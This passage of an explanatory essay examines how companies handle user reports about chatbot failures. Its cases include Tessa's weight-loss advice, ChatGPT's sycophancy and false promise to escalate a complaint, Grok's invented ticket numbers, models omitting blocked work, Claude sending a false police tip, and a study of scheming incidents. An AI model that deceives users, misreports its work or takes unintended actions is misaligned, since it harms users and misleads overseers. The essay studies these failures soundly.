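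The second explanation came from Cass. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, passed it on in an email to VentureBeat, which the AI Incident Database also reproduces. Some people probably were trying to trick Tessa that week, but much of the extra traffic had an innocent cause. On 24 May, news came out that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline while promoting Tessa, and many people would have wanted to see what the chatbot was like. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, himself thanked people who had tested it out of concern.

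Rauws also admitted at the time that Cass was still trying to work out how a "closed system" could have produced the advice, according to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*. So the "bad actors" explanation came before the operator understood its own software. He later told reporters that a 2022 systems upgrade had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson replied that NEDA hadn't been told about it and wouldn't have approved it.

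### A clean record that wasn't clean

Thompson also relied on Tessa's record. She told VentureBeat that 5,289 people had used the chatbot and that "we hadn’t seen anything like that". In a statement to the Daily Dot, she put the number at more than 2,500.

Users who don't complain may still have received harmful messages. Thompson told HuffPost that such messages would be unacceptable even 0.1% of the time. At that rate, about five of the 5,289 people would have received one. If each of those five had a one in ten chance of complaining, there would be a 59% chance that NEDA heard from none of them. Some of the 5,289 had used Tessa before the upgrade, when it couldn't write its own answers.

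NEDA had received at least one related complaint. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity. Tessa had advised her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over a bag of chips. Someone quickly removed the wording. Rauws said it had been part of Tessa's prewritten text, though Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it.

Rauws described a second complaint, from early 2023, that was much more like Maxwell's. He said NEDA had told Cass about an answer from the generative feature that fell outside its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it right away. Thompson said she didn't know what he was referring to. If Rauws was right, NEDA had already seen Tessa write an unapproved answer a few months before Chase called Maxwell a liar. Each complaint had led to a quick repair, but apparently nobody had connected the two and asked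 why a chatbot with a fixed script kept departing from it.

Chase's accusation that Maxwell was lying didn't delay the shutdown for long, because Maxwell had screenshots, an audience, and a psychologist who could repeat the result. A patient who had closed the chat window without saving anything would not have had this support, and NEDA might still have the complaint on file as a lie.

### A chatbot that offered to file the report

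OpenAI's replies to Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, show how a complaint can produce no result even when nobody disputes it. Over about three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, obtained the full transcript and analysed it that October in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

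When Brooks realised ChatGPT had misled him, he told it he wanted to report the problem to OpenAI. ChatGPT answered that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way of doing this. Brooks then contacted the company himself and received several automated replies before he reached a person.

Sending a standard reply doesn't blame the user, but it doesn't triage the report either. Brooks's complaint was strong evidence about the model because it came with a very long transcript and described a known fault. OpenAI had rolled back an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o only weeks earlier. When Adler ran automated classifiers on a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, more than 85% showed unwavering agreement with him. A company could run a similar check on every complaint that includes a conversation, before deciding whether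 the user or the model was at fault.

ChatGPT's false promise could also have stopped the user from making the report. A user who believes the chatbot has alerted the company has no reason to write to it themselves. If one in three users trusts such a promise, the company will receive a third fewer complaints about these conversations, in which its model is making things up.

Something similar seems to have happened with Grok. The Guardian described a user who believed for months that Grok was sending senior staff suggested edits for Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. Grok had invented internal messages and ticket numbers.

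That case came from *Scheming in the wild*, a 2026 study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users didn't intend. The researchers collected more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 698 incidents related to scheming. In some, AI systems ignored direct instructions, got around safeguards or lied to users. The researchers considered none of the incidents catastrophic.

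The 698 incidents are about 0.4% of the transcripts, but people mostly share conversations that surprised them, so this figure doesn't measure how often AI systems scheme. Incidents were 4.9 times as common in the last month as in the first, while posts discussing scheming became 1.7 times as common. Growing interest in the subject alone should have raised both by about the same factor. A rapid increase in the number of people using AI agents could explain some of the difference.

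The main problem with a count like this is that it may include fakes and outputs that users provoked. The researchers had only public posts to work from, so they couldn't compare transcripts with the companies' logs. The 698 are best treated as plausible but unverified reports, much like the cover-letter screenshot. The companies could make the count much more reliable by checking even 50 of the reports, chosen at random, against their own logs.

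### What users don't see

Users can report only what they notice, and some of the most worrying behaviour is hard to notice. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two of its tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose a user asks for a summary of ten contracts and the model can open only nine. If the summary reads well and doesn't mention the tenth contract, the user will probably be satisfied. OpenAI's search for conversations in which the user's mood got worse would also miss this, because the user doesn't know anything is wrong.

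OpenAI found this in tests where it knew which file was missing. A company that waited for complaints would have received them late, from the few users who happened to count the contracts, and an engineer might well have concluded that those users had forgotten to attach one. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

Sometimes the person who sees the output isn't a user and doesn't know an AI produced it. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases where Claude took unintended actions on real websites.

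The tip was marked as spam, which was a reasonable way for a police force to treat a worthless message and may have saved detectives some work. But a spam label only means that a tip isn't worth following up. It doesn't prompt anyone to ask who sent it, so evidence that a model was submitting false information to the police stayed in a spam folder. The police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

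No change to how Anthropic handled users' complaints would have helped here, because no user had complained. Anthropic had to look through what its own models had done. This is the main argument of people who think companies shouldn't worry much about misfiled user reports.

### The case for closing most reports

In the invented example, investigating all 1,000 reports at two days each would take 2,000 working days, or about eight people for a year. They would spend 95% of that time on reports in which the model was not at fault. Long runs of false alarms also make people careless. Even with 50 real failures among the reports, an engineer has about a one in five chance of finding none in 30 consecutive reports.

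The same eight people might find more by testing the model themselves. During training, before any customer could have complained, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's notes about deceiving users. Its monitor of internal coding agents also detected incidents that employees hadn't reported.

Sydney also partly supports this argument. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting its unreleased model into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. According to the LessWrong discussion, OpenAI thought the model needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". So people who had worked with the model expected the trouble without Gupta's post, and Microsoft launched anyway.

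But that history also shows why internal knowledge isn't always enough. An executive can easily weigh a partner's warning about what might go wrong against a launch date, whereas a complaint is evidence that it has already gone wrong for a real person. Suppose the warning alone had persuaded an executive that serious hostility after the launch was 30% likely. Suppose also that a post like Gupta's was five times as likely to appear if the problem was real as if it wasn't. Reading the post should then have raised the executive's estimate to about 68%.

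Internal testing also protects users only if it happens before release. If Kokotajlo's account is right, Microsoft released a model in India without the safety board's approval, and the board first learned of this from users' complaints about strange replies.

Closing most reports quickly is therefore defensible, and often sensible, as long as the company doesn't treat its closed reports as findings. Rechecking 60 closed reports would take 120 working days, about 6% of the year's work for the eight people in the example, and they could spend most of the remaining time on testing.

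### Whether a dismissed report has ever hidden deliberate deception

No publicly known case shows a company dismissing a user's report and later discovering that the model had been deliberately deceiving people. Deception counts as deliberate here if the model had the correct information, or knew that it didn't, and misled someone anyway.

Sydney was openly hostile, so there was little to conceal. Tessa gave bad advice because Cass had changed what the chatbot could do. Copilot told Colin Fraser that it often lied, but a chatbot playing the Joker would write that whether or not it was true.

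Brooks's case comes closest. ChatGPT told him something false about its own abilities, which made OpenAI less likely to hear about the problem, and when he complained, he got a series of automated replies. This still doesn't show intent. A model trained on text in which helpful staff promise to escalate complaints may make the same promise without representing internally that it can't keep it. Grok kept inventing ticket numbers for months, which is harder to excuse, but outsiders can see only the replies in that case too.

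An investigator would want to see the model's reasoning to tell a deliberate lie from a confident mistake. OpenAI could call GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour deceptive because it had the model's notes. A user's report of the same behaviour would have looked like an ordinary complaint about a factual error.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exist. A company that has closed a report has no reason to go back and read the model's reasoning, so a wrongly closed report is unlikely to be discovered. If such cases were common, though, some would probably have surfaced by now, because many former employees have spoken publicly about their companies' failings and many users publish their transcripts.

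The evidence also disappears. Reopening an old report requires a saved copy of the conversation, and preferably the reasoning and the exact version of the model that produced it. Microsoft's forum thread about Sydney was still up when Schmidt found it, but the forum had been taken down by July 2025, and Gupta's complaint is now available only as an archived copy.
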